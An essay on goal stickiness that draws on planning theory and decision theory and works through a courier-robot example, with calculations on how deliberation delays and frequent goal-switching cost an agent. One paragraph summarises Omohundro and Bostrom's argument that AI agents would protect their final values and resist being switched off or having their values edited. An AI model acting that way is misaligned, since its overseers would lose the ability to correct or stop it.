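# Goal stickiness: why agents need settled goals and what constant revision costs them

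## What a goal is and what makes it sticky

Goal stickiness is the tendency of an adopted goal to persist, so that dropping it takes a stronger reason than not adopting it would have. A student who has enrolled for a chemistry degree, for example, usually needs a stronger reason to leave than would have kept her from enrolling. The topic belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies how people make decisions and act on them, and to decision theory and the theory of planning agents, which study how a decision-maker with limited time and information ought to proceed. Psychologists also study stickiness, and their computational models of choice often include a parameter for "stickiness" or "perseverance bias". Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) point out in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that modellers have tended to treat it as a nuisance or a bias.

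Most things worth doing take time, and an agent keeps learning while it does them. Some of what it learns bears on whether the goal was a good choice. If it ignores all of this information, it will sometimes finish things that no longer matter, but if it lets every piece reopen the choice, it may finish very little.

### Agents, desires, goals and plans

For example, a courier robot might be carrying a crate from a warehouse to a depot several hours' drive away. On the way, it receives an information feed with new orders from closer customers, changes in what customers will pay, and reports of traffic ahead.

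The robot is an agent in the sense that Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, takes from artificial intelligence research. It is in a changing environment, has goals, and can learn from that environment and act on it to further those goals. None of this requires consciousness. When we say the robot has desires or commitments, we are describing the functions of certain states in its control system.

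A desire is a pull towards some outcome. An agent can have many desires at once, and they can conflict. The robot may want both a full battery and the fee for an order two streets away. A final value is what the agent cares about for its own sake. If the robot's final value is the income from its deliveries, it heads to the depot only because a customer will pay for the crate.

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent has adopted as something to bring about and that guides its actions over time. Here the goal is for the crate to be at the depot. Holton and colleagues use nearly the same definition, and they distinguish the goal from the actions that lead to it and from its utility, which is how much it is worth to the agent. Most goals describe a state that does not yet exist, but Edvardsson Björnberg (2016), in *Setting and Revising Goals*, notes that a goal can also be to keep things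 as they are, such as staying married while the relationship gets worse.

An intention is a commitment to a future action or outcome that guides later thought and resists reconsideration. This idea comes mainly from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. For example, a robot may intend to deliver a crate and to recharge at a station halfway. A plan is the set of steps by which an agent means to reach its goal. Cariani, following Bratman, describes a plan as a bundle of intentions linked as means to ends, and stresses that it leaves many details open. Someone who plans to cook pasta on Saturday intends to buy cheese, but has no intention about exactly how many grams to buy or whether to put the pasta or the oil in the trolley first.

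Goals and intentions overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. Edvardsson Björnberg treats the difference as one of strength. "I desire to practise the violin for fourteen hours this week, but I shall not" makes sense. It typically stops making sense if "I desire" is replaced with "my goal is", and the contradiction is even plainer with "I intend". When an agent is already working towards an outcome, "goal" and "intention" mean nearly the same thing, though an agent can also intend a single step.

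Each of these things can change while the others stay largely as they were:

| What changes | What happens to the courier | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | A well-paid order appears nearby, and the robot now has some pull towards it | Final value, goal, intentions, plan |
| Plan | A bridge closes, and the robot takes the coast road | Final value, goal, the intention to deliver |
| Intention | Loading runs late, so the robot gives up leaving at noon and settles on one o'clock | Final value, goal, and the plan, which set the route but not the hour |
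| Goal | The customer cancels; the robot drives on to the depot, now to collect a different load | Final value and, for the moment, every step of the route |
| Final value | The operator rewrites the software to rank low emissions above income, and the depot trip still comes out best | Goal, intentions, plan |
| Agent | The robot breaks down, and a second one with the same software takes over the crate | Everything else |

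### The asymmetry that defines stickiness

Stickiness depends on the difference between two amounts of evidence. Holton and colleagues, summarising what philosophers say about intentions, state that it takes more contrary evidence to make an agent re-evaluate an intention than it took evidence to form it. The two amounts are easiest to compare when both are contrary evidence. For example, the robot might have declined the depot job if the forecast delay had been twenty minutes, but once it has taken the job, it reconsiders only if the forecast delay reaches fifty minutes. If *w* is the amount of contrary evidence that would have stopped the agent from adopting the goal, and *r* is the amount that makes the agent reconsider it, the goal is sticky when *r* is greater than *w*. The difference, here thirty minutes, is one measure of how sticky the goal is.

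The comparison is meaningful only if nothing else changes. A robot two-thirds of the way to the depot has only a third of the drive left, so finishing takes less time, and even an agent with no stickiness might continue despite a delay that would have stopped it at the warehouse. The best time to test for stickiness is therefore just after the robot has chosen, before it has moved. Experimenters who work with people use the same idea. According to Holton and colleagues, they compare choices between the same options before and after a person has selected a goal, or they estimate how much people value offers that fit the goal relative to other sources of reward. They are looking for an effect that arises only because an action serves the selected goal.

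Bad news about a goal can lead an agent to reconsider it, which means reopening the question of whether to keep it, or to revise it, which means changing or dropping it. Treating the two as the same causes much confusion. Cariani insists on the distinction and illustrates it with a traveller who has booked a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. The traveller first faces the question of whether to reconsider her plan at all. If she does and chooses the concert, she then has to change the rest of her plans to fit, starting with the New York hotel. She may also reconsider and still go to the musical.

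Some writers don't distinguish between reconsidering a goal and revising it. Edvardsson Björnberg uses "goal revision" and "goal reconsideration" interchangeably, though she grants that one could argue for a difference. Theobald et al. (2025), who study how people respond to success and failure, define goal revision as a process of assessing, appraising and adjusting goals, which covers both. Using one term for both does little harm if all that matters is whether the goal changes. The distinction matters more when time and computing power are limited, because reconsidering a goal uses them up even if the goal stays the same. Edvardsson Björnberg's own argument also seems to need the distinction, since she holds that a change of belief can give an agent a prima facie reason to reconsider a goal without giving sufficient reason, all things considered, to revise it.

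A goal can stick in two ways. One courier rarely reconsiders its choice, but when it does, it compares the depot with the alternatives without favoring either. Another reconsiders with every message but always gives the depot some extra weight because it is the current goal. Holton and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a filter that keeps other options out of view and a bonus on options that fit the goal. The couriers may look alike from outside, since both mostly keep driving, but the second thinks more. If a clearly better order comes in, the first may never examine it, while the second will examine it and take it if it is better by more than the bonus.

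### Habit, belief, sunk costs and final values

Habit is one of several other things that can keep an agent on course. It attaches to an action, which the agent repeats when a familiar cue appears. A robot that habitually leaves a roundabout by the second exit may do so even on days when the depot lies the other way. A sticky goal attaches instead to an outcome, and can leave the agent very free to choose the means. Holton and colleagues note that people are often flexible about how they carry out a goal while hardly re-evaluating the goal itself. A cook whose usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets may drive across town for them rather than consider a different recipe.

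An agent with a sticky goal can have beliefs as accurate as any other agent's. If a courier with a sticky goal is told that a bridge is down, it accepts the report and expects to arrive late, but keeps the depot as its destination. A courier with a stubborn belief would fail to take in the report and keep treating the bridge as open.

Sunk costs are money, time or effort that the agent has already spent and cannot get back. An agent honours them when it treats them as a reason to carry on, as a courier would if it pressed ahead because turning round would "waste" the electricity it had used. A goal can be sticky before the agent has spent anything, and Holton and colleagues cite evidence that people hold on to a selected goal even then. An agent that carries on late in a task isn't necessarily honouring sunk costs either, since it has good reason to finish if doing so takes little more money,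 time or effort.

A well-known argument holds that agents will protect their final values, but it does not extend to all their goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that encode what they ultimately want. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains that an agent is more likely to bring about what it now ultimately wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals (his term for final values). He limits the argument to final goals and adds that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. When the customer cancels, for example, the courier drops the delivery because it still cares about income exactly as much as before. An agent may therefore revise its adopted goals freely and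 sensibly to serve final values that never change. Resistance to correction by other people is a separate property. The chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues separately that a robot would resist being switched off because it plays no chess while off. A sticky goal implies neither kind of resistance. A courier could keep heading for its depot through a dozen traffic reports and still turn round as soon as its operator recalled it. Another could change destination every hour and still block every attempt to edit its values.

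Even for final values, the argument describes a tendency with exceptions. Bostrom allows that an agent might adopt keeping its agreements as a new final goal so that others will trust it enough to deal with it. Omohundro mentions an agent that deletes part of a large utility function because it expects never to use that part. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looks for weaknesses in the theory in four ways. The argument fits people less well than it fits the courier. Bostrom remarks that people often seem content to let their final values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. A person who is unsure of her final values cannot always tell whether she has dropped a goal or changed what she cares about.

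### What goals are for

An agent with final values could, in principle, do without goals and ask at every moment which action serves those values best. Decision theory offers little help on why it should do otherwise, since it usually takes goals as given and looks for the best means to them. Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, turn to the goals themselves. Agents normally set a goal in order to achieve it, and Edvardsson and Hansson call a goal "achievement-inducing" when having it does in fact further its own achievement. Olsson (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, renders this, as a first approximation, in terms of probability. For an agent *S* and a goal *G*:

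P(*S* attains *G* | *S* sets itself *G*) > P(*S* attains *G*)

On this account, a goal is rational if it does this job well enough, even if another goal would do it better.

The formula rules out goals that nobody can fully reach, such as the Swedish transport policy under which no one is to die or suffer serious injury in traffic, so Olsson counts partial attainment. It also favours trivial goals, such as raising a hand, because anyone who sets them will almost certainly succeed. Olsson therefore uses the test only to choose among goals that are equally attractive on other grounds. The inequality can also hold when setting the goal contributes nothing to the result. If the courier sets itself a destination only on days when the roads are clear, having the goal will go with success even if the success is due entirely to the clear roads. The definition in words is the better guide because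 it requires that setting the goal help bring about the result.

Edvardsson and Hansson name four properties that make a goal achievement-inducing. The goal should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating. Precision and evaluability concern what the agent can know, approachability what it can do, and motivation what it wants to do. Olsson's account of them fits the courier closely:

- A precise goal gives a direction and a time. "Crate at the depot by six" does both, and "better service" does neither.
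- An evaluable goal lets the agent tell whether it has arrived and, on a long trip, how far it still has to go. Olsson calls this knowledge of progress crucial for deciding whether to maintain a course of action, change it or give it up.
- An approachable goal is one the agent can reach or at least get nearer to. How near it can get, how surely and at what cost all matter.
- A motivating goal moves the agent to act, and it can do so more or less intensely and for a longer or shorter time.

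These properties can conflict. Edvardsson and Hansson compare a team that aims to win twelve of its twenty games by at least two goals, with further targets for the rest, and a team that aims to beat all its opponents easily. The detailed goal is a better guide for how to play, but the crude one probably motivates the players more, and so may bring more wins. One remedy they suggest is to set goals at several levels, with precise interim targets under an inspiring general aim.

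A goal is useful partly because it leaves the agent with less to think about. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, describes a goal as a filter on options. Someone who has adopted the goal of submitting a philosophy paper on Thursday will typically stop considering a week's climbing in the mountains. Other people can also plan around the goal. If a courier is reliably bound for a depot, the depot can have a crew ready to unload.

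A concrete goal can also guide action when the values behind it are too remote to do so. Holton and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People take up a sport for exercise or company, but once the game has begun the wish to win takes over, and a player who tried to work out each pass from the value of friendship would not help the team much. But a player who wants to win can also keep playing after the game has stopped doing anything for health or friendship. Over-commitment can arise in this way, when an agent keeps a goal even though the reasons for dropping it outweigh the reasons for keeping it, including the disadvantages of switching.

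Stability is not among the four criteria. Edvardsson Björnberg reports a proposal from management writers that goals should be flexible, with arrangements for continuous revision as conditions change. But in a later chapter she argues that goals need a certain stability if they are to regulate action in the agent's long-term interest. The two demands are compatible if "continuous" means adjusting a delivery time or a target figure now and then. Taken literally, continuous revision would stop the goal from filtering options, since a courier that reconsiders its destination with every message has as many options to think through as a courier with no destination.

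## Why an agent with limited time needs settled goals

The main argument for settled goals comes from Bratman's theory of planning. Bratman (1987) developed the theory in a book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design for artificial agents. The argument has three premises:

1. Many worthwhile outcomes take many steps and pay only on completion.
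2. Deliberation takes time, and the world changes while the agent deliberates.
3. Later choices, and the plans of other agents, build on the agent's earlier choices.

An agent with limited time therefore does better if it keeps each goal by default, without justifying it again at every step, and reconsiders only when something gives it reason to. This is only a default because, as Bratman and colleagues point out, agents form their plans on incomplete information and sometimes have to give them up.

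### Outcomes that pay only on completion

Suppose a courier can take a crate to a depot, which takes three hours and pays 90, or fill local orders for 20 an hour. Three hours of local work would earn 60, so the depot trip pays more if the courier finishes it. But a courier that gives up after two hours and does local work for the third earns only 20, because the customer pays nothing for a crate that has travelled two-thirds of the way. Changing plans loses much less when partly finished work still has value. Someone who stops picking apples after an hour keeps the apples she has picked.

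The individual steps of such a task are worth little on their own, so it is hard to choose them one at a time. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that an agent should choose its actions indirectly, by choosing plans that prescribe them. According to the paper, a realistic agent cannot aim to find optimal plans. If so, the mere thought that a better plan might exist is a poor reason to reopen a goal, since the agent could nearly always have that thought.

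Even an agent with no stickiness has a reason to continue once it has made progress. After two hours on the road, the courier can earn 90 by driving one more hour. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, lists this "snowball effect" among the supports Bratman gives for stable intentions: acting on an intention moves the agent closer to its target and further from the target of a competing plan. The effect is weakest in the first few minutes, when the courier has made almost no progress and would switch for an offer only slightly better than the depot job.

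### Deliberation in a changing world

Bratman and colleagues call an agent resource-bounded if it cannot perform arbitrarily large computations in constant time, which is true of every person and robot. Decision theorists often describe an agent that works out which available action has the highest expected utility. Bratman and colleagues grant that an agent with unlimited resources could perhaps do this at every instant. A real agent needs time to calculate, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the calculation's assumptions.

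In a simple model, changes relevant to the choice arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and the agent deliberates for a time *d*. The probability that nothing relevant changes before it finishes is e^(−λ*d*). If one such change arrives every ten minutes on average, the agent's assumptions have a 61% chance of still holding after five minutes of deliberation and a 14% chance after twenty.

Reopening a goal also takes more thought than choosing it did. Bratman (1992) observes in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that by then the agent has usually adjusted its other plans to fit the goal. It has to check each alternative against those plans and work out how to achieve it.

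The premise that the world changes while an agent deliberates can also count against settled goals. If five minutes is long enough for a deliberation to go out of date, a goal the agent chose this morning is probably even more outdated. The argument therefore can't show that old goals are likely to be right. It shows only that keeping them takes little further thought, while choosing new ones takes time and the choice may already be out of date when the agent makes it.

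Thinking doesn't always delay action. A courier can compute while it drives. If it is choosing between the depot and a customer, and both routes follow the same road for the next hour, it can spend that hour deciding and lose almost nothing. Indecision hurts it only when it reaches the fork and has to either stop or take a road that may be the wrong one.

### Choices that rest on earlier choices

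Bratman gives the example of his flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday. Once he has settled on the flight, he can work out when to leave his hotel, and his wife can plan to meet him when he arrives. If he later reconsiders the flight, he puts these arrangements at risk.

Other people also respond to how firm an agent's goals usually are. Bratman notes that if he knows a friend rarely reconsiders a lunch appointment, he will be more willing to arrange one and will go further out of his way to keep it. Agents respond to their own firmness in the same way. An author who knows she won't reconsider her book at every piece of news can more easily justify the sacrifices she makes in its early stages.

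Suppose the courier expects that, half the time, it will abandon the depot trip after two hours and switch to ordinary local work. It earns 90 if it finishes the trip and 20 if it doesn't, an average of 55. Three hours of local orders would bring in 60, so this courier does better to take those, even though the depot trip would pay more if it could count on finishing.

In some joint projects each person's goal depends directly on the other's, so if one wavers, the other loses a reason to continue. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman describes two people who intend to travel to Boston together, each of whom will keep the intention only as long as the other does. The trip may be no fun alone, each may need the other's help to board the plane, or they may have exchanged promises.

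The more someone has built on a goal, the more this premise adds. A person who has decided which novel to read this evening can change her mind without upsetting anything. But when much depends on a goal, dropping it is disruptive even if it was a poor choice, so the premise is also a reason to choose goals carefully.

### How plans do this work

Bratman gives two answers to the question "Why don't we just cross our bridges when we come to them?" The first is that we often have little time to think when we have to act. A courier approaching a motorway junction has a few seconds to choose an exit, but if it settled its destination at the warehouse, the careful thinking it did there can guide its choice. The second is that we need to coordinate. A traveller who doesn't decide on her flight until Sunday evening may find that the plane is full and that nobody has come to meet her.

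A plan helps first by settling a question. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who has planned to attend a meeting. She no longer has to weigh whether to go, and she can assume in her other reasoning that she will be there. She might, for instance, offer to bring a colleague the papers.

Plans can do this even though they leave many details open, like the plan to cook pasta on Saturday, and may leave whole hours of the day unplanned. An agent has reason to leave details for later because its thinking time and knowledge are limited, and it will often know more when the time comes. Leaving details open also avoids needless conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves open how to pay for the book.

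A detail left open in a plan gives the agent a definite problem to work on. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today must work out how to get it. She can compare the library with the shop without considering everything else she might do with her day. She can put this off only until further delay would endanger the plan. Bratman calls the requirement to fill in the necessary steps in time "means-end coherence".

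Existing plans also rule out options that conflict with them. Bratman could take the afternoon limousine to the airport, but he has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so he compares only the taxi and the bus, weighing speed and convenience against cost. He doesn't think wishes have to be consistent in this way. As he remarks in Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, a person can wish to be a millionaire and also wish not to spend much time earning money. She usually can't carry out plans for both.

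A settled goal can greatly reduce the number of options an agent has to consider. A courier with twelve open orders that wants to make five stops has 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 = 95,040 possible sequences. If it has settled on reaching the depot by six, and only three of the orders are close enough to the road, it has sixteen possible sequences of three or fewer stops, including making none. This saves time only if the courier can quickly tell which orders to leave out. Bratman and colleagues suggest a quick check for conflicts of time and place, with an override that can readmit an excluded option.

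In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff model this narrowing as the pruning of a tree of possible futures. Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, who could stand for the House again, stand for the Senate or retire. He believes he could retire but doesn't take the option seriously, so he rules it out before comparing payoffs. If he stands for the House again, he is sure to keep his seat, which is worth 200 to him. Winning the Senate race is worth 300 and losing it is worth 100, so if he maximises expected value, he should run for the Senate only if his chance of winning is better than even. He can also commission an opinion poll first and choose which seat to run for once he has the result, which gives him a partial plan of the kind Bratman describes.

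### What remains if thinking is free

Even a very fast reasoner may need settled goals. Cariani quotes a remark by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette that a separate filter on options may be redundant where deliberation is extremely simple. He accepts this for tightly constrained tasks but doubts that it extends to planning in general. Choosing a topic of conversation, deciding when to move on from it, and completing a half-written script are also planning problems, and an agent can't rely on brute computing power to solve them.

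If thinking took no time or effort, an agent could reconsider its goals as often as it liked, and the world would not change before it finished deliberating. It would still not know the future, so it would often have reason to leave details open until it learned more.

The premise about completion would still hold, since the customer wouldn't pay for a crate left by the roadside. But the fast reasoner could account for this whenever it compared its options. It would keep driving because it saw that one more hour earns 90, without giving the depot extra weight for being its current goal.

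The premise about other agents holds up better for a fast reasoner. Bratman agrees with the philosopher Edward McClennen that coordination brings benefits beyond saving time and effort on decisions. If the depot books an unloading crew only for couriers it can count on, a courier that diverts whenever a slightly better order comes in may never get a crew, however fast it thinks. The fast reasoner could take the crew's wasted hour and the damage to its own reputation into account, and these would often keep it from diverting. But the depot would find its behaviour hard to predict without knowing which offers it receives on the way, and could plan much more easily around a courier known to stay on course.

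This advantage depends on what people at the depot expect, and the courier might still gain by diverting once the crew is waiting. Bratman and McClennen disagree about whether an agent should hold to its plan in such cases, and Bratman thinks that doing so can amount to a form of rule worship. The case for stickiness rests mainly on the value of being reliable to others if an agent's judgment is steady and thinking takes it no time or effort, and it is stronger for all other agents because they can also save time and effort by reconsidering less.

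### Agents that store no goals

Bratman accepts that some agents pursue goals without planning. Artificial intelligence researchers built "reactive" agents partly because planning programs had struggled to keep up with changing environments. A reactive agent constantly monitors its surroundings and responds to the present situation. In the purest designs, it stores no goal to keep or drop.

Designers can build such an agent by doing the reasoning beforehand and compiling the results into quick responses, an approach Bratman and colleagues mention in a note. The agent then has little to work out while it acts. This works well if the designers foresaw the situations it will meet and if each situation contains the information it needs. A courier with the rule "if there is a crate on board, drive towards the address on its label" could reach the depot without storing a destination. It would keep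 going as though it had a sticky goal, because the label stays the same. But the rule gives it no way to leave an unloading bay free for a crate it has yet to collect.

Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, tested how far an agent should respond to everything at once. She used Toby Tyrrell's simulated world, in which a small male animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other hazards, keep clean, sleep in its den and reproduce. The animal perceives most things badly beyond its immediate surroundings, and its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

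Tyrrell had compared five designs in this world and judged his own nearly optimal. Its parts all run in parallel and constantly reassess their relevance. It commits to nothing until the final choice of action, so it can pick a compromise that serves several needs, such as a step both towards food and away from a predator. This is strong evidence for the objection, since the animal has many conflicting needs in a dangerous world and the design handles them without settling on any.

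Bryson's own design, Edmund, gives up some of this information to gain persistence. It checks its main drives on every cycle and attends to the most urgent one that the situation has triggered. Each drive keeps its place in its current plan, so the animal can resume a sequence of actions without choosing every step from all its options. A more urgent drive can still interrupt the sequence. Bryson reports that Edmund outperformed Tyrrell's design despite ignoring parts of the environment that would otherwise matter.

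The comparison is fairer than many because Tyrrell wrote the rival program himself. But it covers only one simulated world. Edmund is also a reactive system, so Bryson's result supports adding some persistence to a reactive agent more than it supports elaborate planning. The result also fits the premise about completion, since the animal has to find and court a mate before it can score.

### Replanning and goal revision

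An agent can change its plans as often as it likes and still keep its goal. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) divide practical reasoning into deliberation, which is deciding what state of affairs to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to achieve it. The courier redid only its means-ends reasoning when a bridge closed and it took the coast road to the same destination. Some very successful machines recompute their plans at every step, but that is evidence against settled goals only if they also redo their deliberation.

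Engineers use receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, to run chemical plants and steer vehicles. At each step the controller measures the present state *x*₀ and looks for the sequence of control actions *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ that minimises

ℓ(*x*₀, *u*₀) + ℓ(*x*₁, *u*₁) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁) + *V*(*x*ₙ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a single step, *V* is the penalty for ending in a given state, and a model of the system predicts each state from the one before. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and solves the problem again, so it may discard the rest of its plan every second. In the standard version, however, ℓ, *V* and the target they encode stay the same from one calculation to the next.

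The last term matters especially when the reward lies beyond the horizon. A courier that looked only one hour ahead would compare 20 from local orders with nothing from the first hour of the depot trip. It would stay local, face the same comparison an hour later and never set out. Its designers could correct this by crediting it with 30 for each hour's progress towards the depot, so that the first hour of the trip would be worth 30 instead of nothing. The credit stands in for the distant goal, and it works only if it stays in place while the courier recalculates its route.

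A chess program likewise searches again after each of its opponent's moves. It may drop an attack that looked best one move earlier, but its objective is still to get the best result it can. Its success shows that constant replanning can work well when the objective is fixed and the search fits within the time on the clock, but not that constantly revising goals would work.

An agent can sometimes manage without settled intermediate goals. A chess program, for example, can abandon an attack whenever it finds a better move. But the rules of chess never change, the program can see the whole position, and it gains nothing by letting its opponent rely on its next move. A courier has incomplete information and a crew waiting at the depot. It can change its route as long as it still arrives at six, but if it changes its destination, the crew will have nothing to unload.

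## How unlimited revision can stop an agent from achieving anything

A courier that changes its destination once may lose an hour or two, but one that can reconsider its destination without limit might never deliver a crate. People often call this paralysis, a word that covers four different failures. A remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

| Failure | What happens to the courier | What this assumes |
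|---|---|---|
| Regress | It thinks about whether to think further and never gets to the choice itself | It has to think out every decision first, including the decision to stop thinking |
| Obsolescence | Its options change before it has finished comparing them | Changes arrive quickly compared with the time a decision takes, and each one undoes earlier thinking |
| Dithering | It sets off, but turns round before it arrives anywhere | Switching destroys progress, and the best-looking goal changes often compared with the length of the task |
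| Near-tie | Two destinations look almost equally good, and it settles on neither in time | It has to pick one or the other by a deadline, and what it bases the choice on varies continuously |

### Regress: thinking about whether to think

Thinking takes time, so an agent has to decide how much of it to do. If that decision also needs thought, the agent has to decide how long to spend on it too, and so on without end. According to *Cognitive Economics*, a post on an economics blog, working out how long to think is almost always harder than the original decision. This seems right if the agent wants an exact answer. To know what ten more minutes of thought are worth, the courier would need to know what it might conclude in that time and how much better off each conclusion would leave it, in addition to everything that bears on the choice of destination.

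Standard decision theory tells people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π would therefore have to calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

In Lipman's example, an agent has two options. One pays $100, and the other pays $200 unless a particular 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The agent can see the number, so in a sense it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know which option is better until it works out whether the number is prime. It could use a calculator or look for a shortcut. It may not know how long each method would take, or whether the calculator can handle a number that long, so it could first buy a book of algorithms, but then it would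 have to choose which book.

Lipman treats this as a sequence of growing sets of options. Let *A* be the set of actions and *U*(*O*) the agent's uncertainty about a set of options *O*. *D*(*U*(*O*)) is then the set of options it has once it can also try to reduce that uncertainty. Each round of the regress applies the operation Φ(*O*) = *D*(*U*(*O*)), which gives

*A*, Φ(*A*), Φ(Φ(*A*)), …

The regress ends if there is some set *F* for which Φ(*F*) = *F*, because every way of thinking further about the options in *F* is then already in *F*. Lipman proves that such a set exists, though the sequence may have to continue past all the finite levels to reach it. For instance, an agent could do one calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, and that procedure wouldn't be in any finite level. The finite levels are enough if each calculation has finitely many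 possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty, and if there is a limit on how many calculations the agent can make. The general proof needs only a much looser limit on how much one calculation can reveal.

Lipman says that the economist works through this sequence to describe the agent's situation completely. The agent doesn't have to do so. It takes whichever option looks best to it, and it can always act without calculating at all. This removes much of the threat of a regress, which would stop an agent only if it had to finish thinking at every level before acting. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will act soon or well. The agent may misjudge its options badly, and Lipman allows them to include procedures that never stop calculating.

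Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that these infinite sequences have much to do with the problems limited agents face. He considers someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can choose an amount, choose a way of working out the amount, or think about how to choose a way of working it out. Each level is much harder to think through than the one below, and the benefit soon shrinks. Thorstad proposes assessing each level separately. On many views of agency, people face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to considerations at higher ones. Even if they did face a twelfth level, it might be rational to do nothing there.

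Thorstad also describes an increasingly popular view that people decide whether to think more by relying largely on feelings that arise while they think, such as a sense that an answer is wrong. On this view, they don't need a theory of their own reasoning. A courier could similarly use a quick test to decide which messages deserve thought.

Stopping early can still produce a poor choice. Thorstad imagines someone who books the first hotel room that meets her requirements and misses a much better one a mile outside her chosen area. He says she chose rationally but made an irrational booking. Lipman and Thorstad disagree about whether a theory of limited agents has to solve the whole hierarchy at once, but on either account an agent can act without working through it first.

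### A standard that no plan can meet

An agent can also get stuck without a regress if it insists on the best possible plan. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock considers the rule that an agent may adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value. His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices.

Suppose delivering to the first office is worth 10 and delivering to the second is worth 8. The robot can make the second plan better by adding an unrelated errand. If recharging its battery is worth 5, delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 13. But delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 15, and adding another errand worth 4 to the second plan raises its value to 17. The robot can keep extending plans this way, so every plan has a better competitor and the robot can never adopt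 any plan under the rule.

The robot could avoid this problem by comparing only plans that cover the rest of its existence, since it can't add anything to those. But Pollock calculates that an agent that tracked just 300 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. By the estimate he cites, the universe contains far fewer elementary particles, about 10⁷⁸.

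Pollock proposes that the agent should instead ask whether a new plan improves the whole set of plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. If it has adopted no plans and has thought of only one, it only has to compare that plan with doing nothing. Similarly, when the courier decides whether to keep a goal, it only has to compare that goal with alternatives it has worked out.

### Obsolescence: decisions that go out of date

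Martha Pollack points out in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that while an agent deliberates, new options can appear, old ones can disappear, and the value of any option can change.

The damage depends on what the agent does with each change. Suppose the courier needs *d* minutes to choose a destination and starts again from the beginning whenever something changes. If changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a minute, the expected time before it finishes is

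(e^(λ*d*) − 1)/λ

With one change every ten minutes on average, a five-minute decision takes about six and a half minutes. A twenty-minute decision takes about 64 minutes, and an hour-long one takes about 67 hours, so in practice the courier would never finish it.

But few changes require a fresh start. If the courier loses an option it was going to reject anyway, it has nothing to redo, and it may only need to compare a new order with the best one so far. If it keeps its earlier work and spends *m* minutes taking in each change, the expected time is *d*/(1 − λ*m*), as long as λ*m* is less than 1. If each change takes two minutes, the hour-long decision takes 75 minutes. If each takes ten minutes or more, the courier can't expect to catch up, however simple the original decision was.

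The courier could ignore the changes and finish deliberating, but Pollack warns that an agent that does this regardless of what has happened is unlikely to decide rationally. It could instead set a deadline and choose using whatever information it has by then. The choice may be slightly out of date, but the courier will have set off. Pollack calls this trading the quality of a decision for its timeliness.

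### Dithering: switching before anything is finished

A dithering agent acts all the time, but it may achieve nothing because it keeps abandoning its work. This can happen even if it thinks instantly and has perfectly up-to-date information.

A simple calculation illustrates how bad this can get. Suppose every goal takes *n* steps and pays only on completion. At each step there is a probability *q* that another goal overtakes the current one, in which case the agent switches and loses all its progress. The probability is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and thinking takes no time. Let *E*ₖ be the expected number of steps before the agent has taken *k* in a row without switching. It first has to take *k* − 1 in a row and then one more, and with probability *q* it then has to start again:

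*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *q* × *E*ₖ

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, this gives

*E*ₙ = ((1 − *q*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*q*

The expected number of steps before the agent finishes anything is:

| Chance of switching at each step | 5-step goals | 10-step goals | 20-step goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 19 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 115 | 4,174 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 2,046 | 2,097,150 |

An agent that never switches goals finishes a ten-step goal in ten steps. If it has an even chance of switching to a new goal at each step, it needs 2,046 steps on average to finish one. If each step takes a minute, the same agent would need about four years on average to complete its first twenty-minute goal. Switching delays short goals much less. With the same chance of switching, an agent with one-step goals needs only two steps on average to complete one.

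The result depends heavily on the assumption that switching destroys progress. Suppose instead that the agent has two ten-step goals and can always resume where it left off. However often it switches, it will finish one of them by the nineteenth step, because it can take at most nine steps towards each without completing either. By the twentieth step it will have finished both. Similarly, someone who alternates between two reports and saves her work each time will finish both, though the first may be late.

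The average of 2,046 steps also depends on the chance of switching staying the same throughout. Progress usually lowers that chance by making the current goal harder to beat. Suppose the agent has an even chance of switching at each of the first three steps, but after that is close enough to finishing that it always continues, like the courier two hours into its three-hour trip to the depot. The average then falls to 21 steps.

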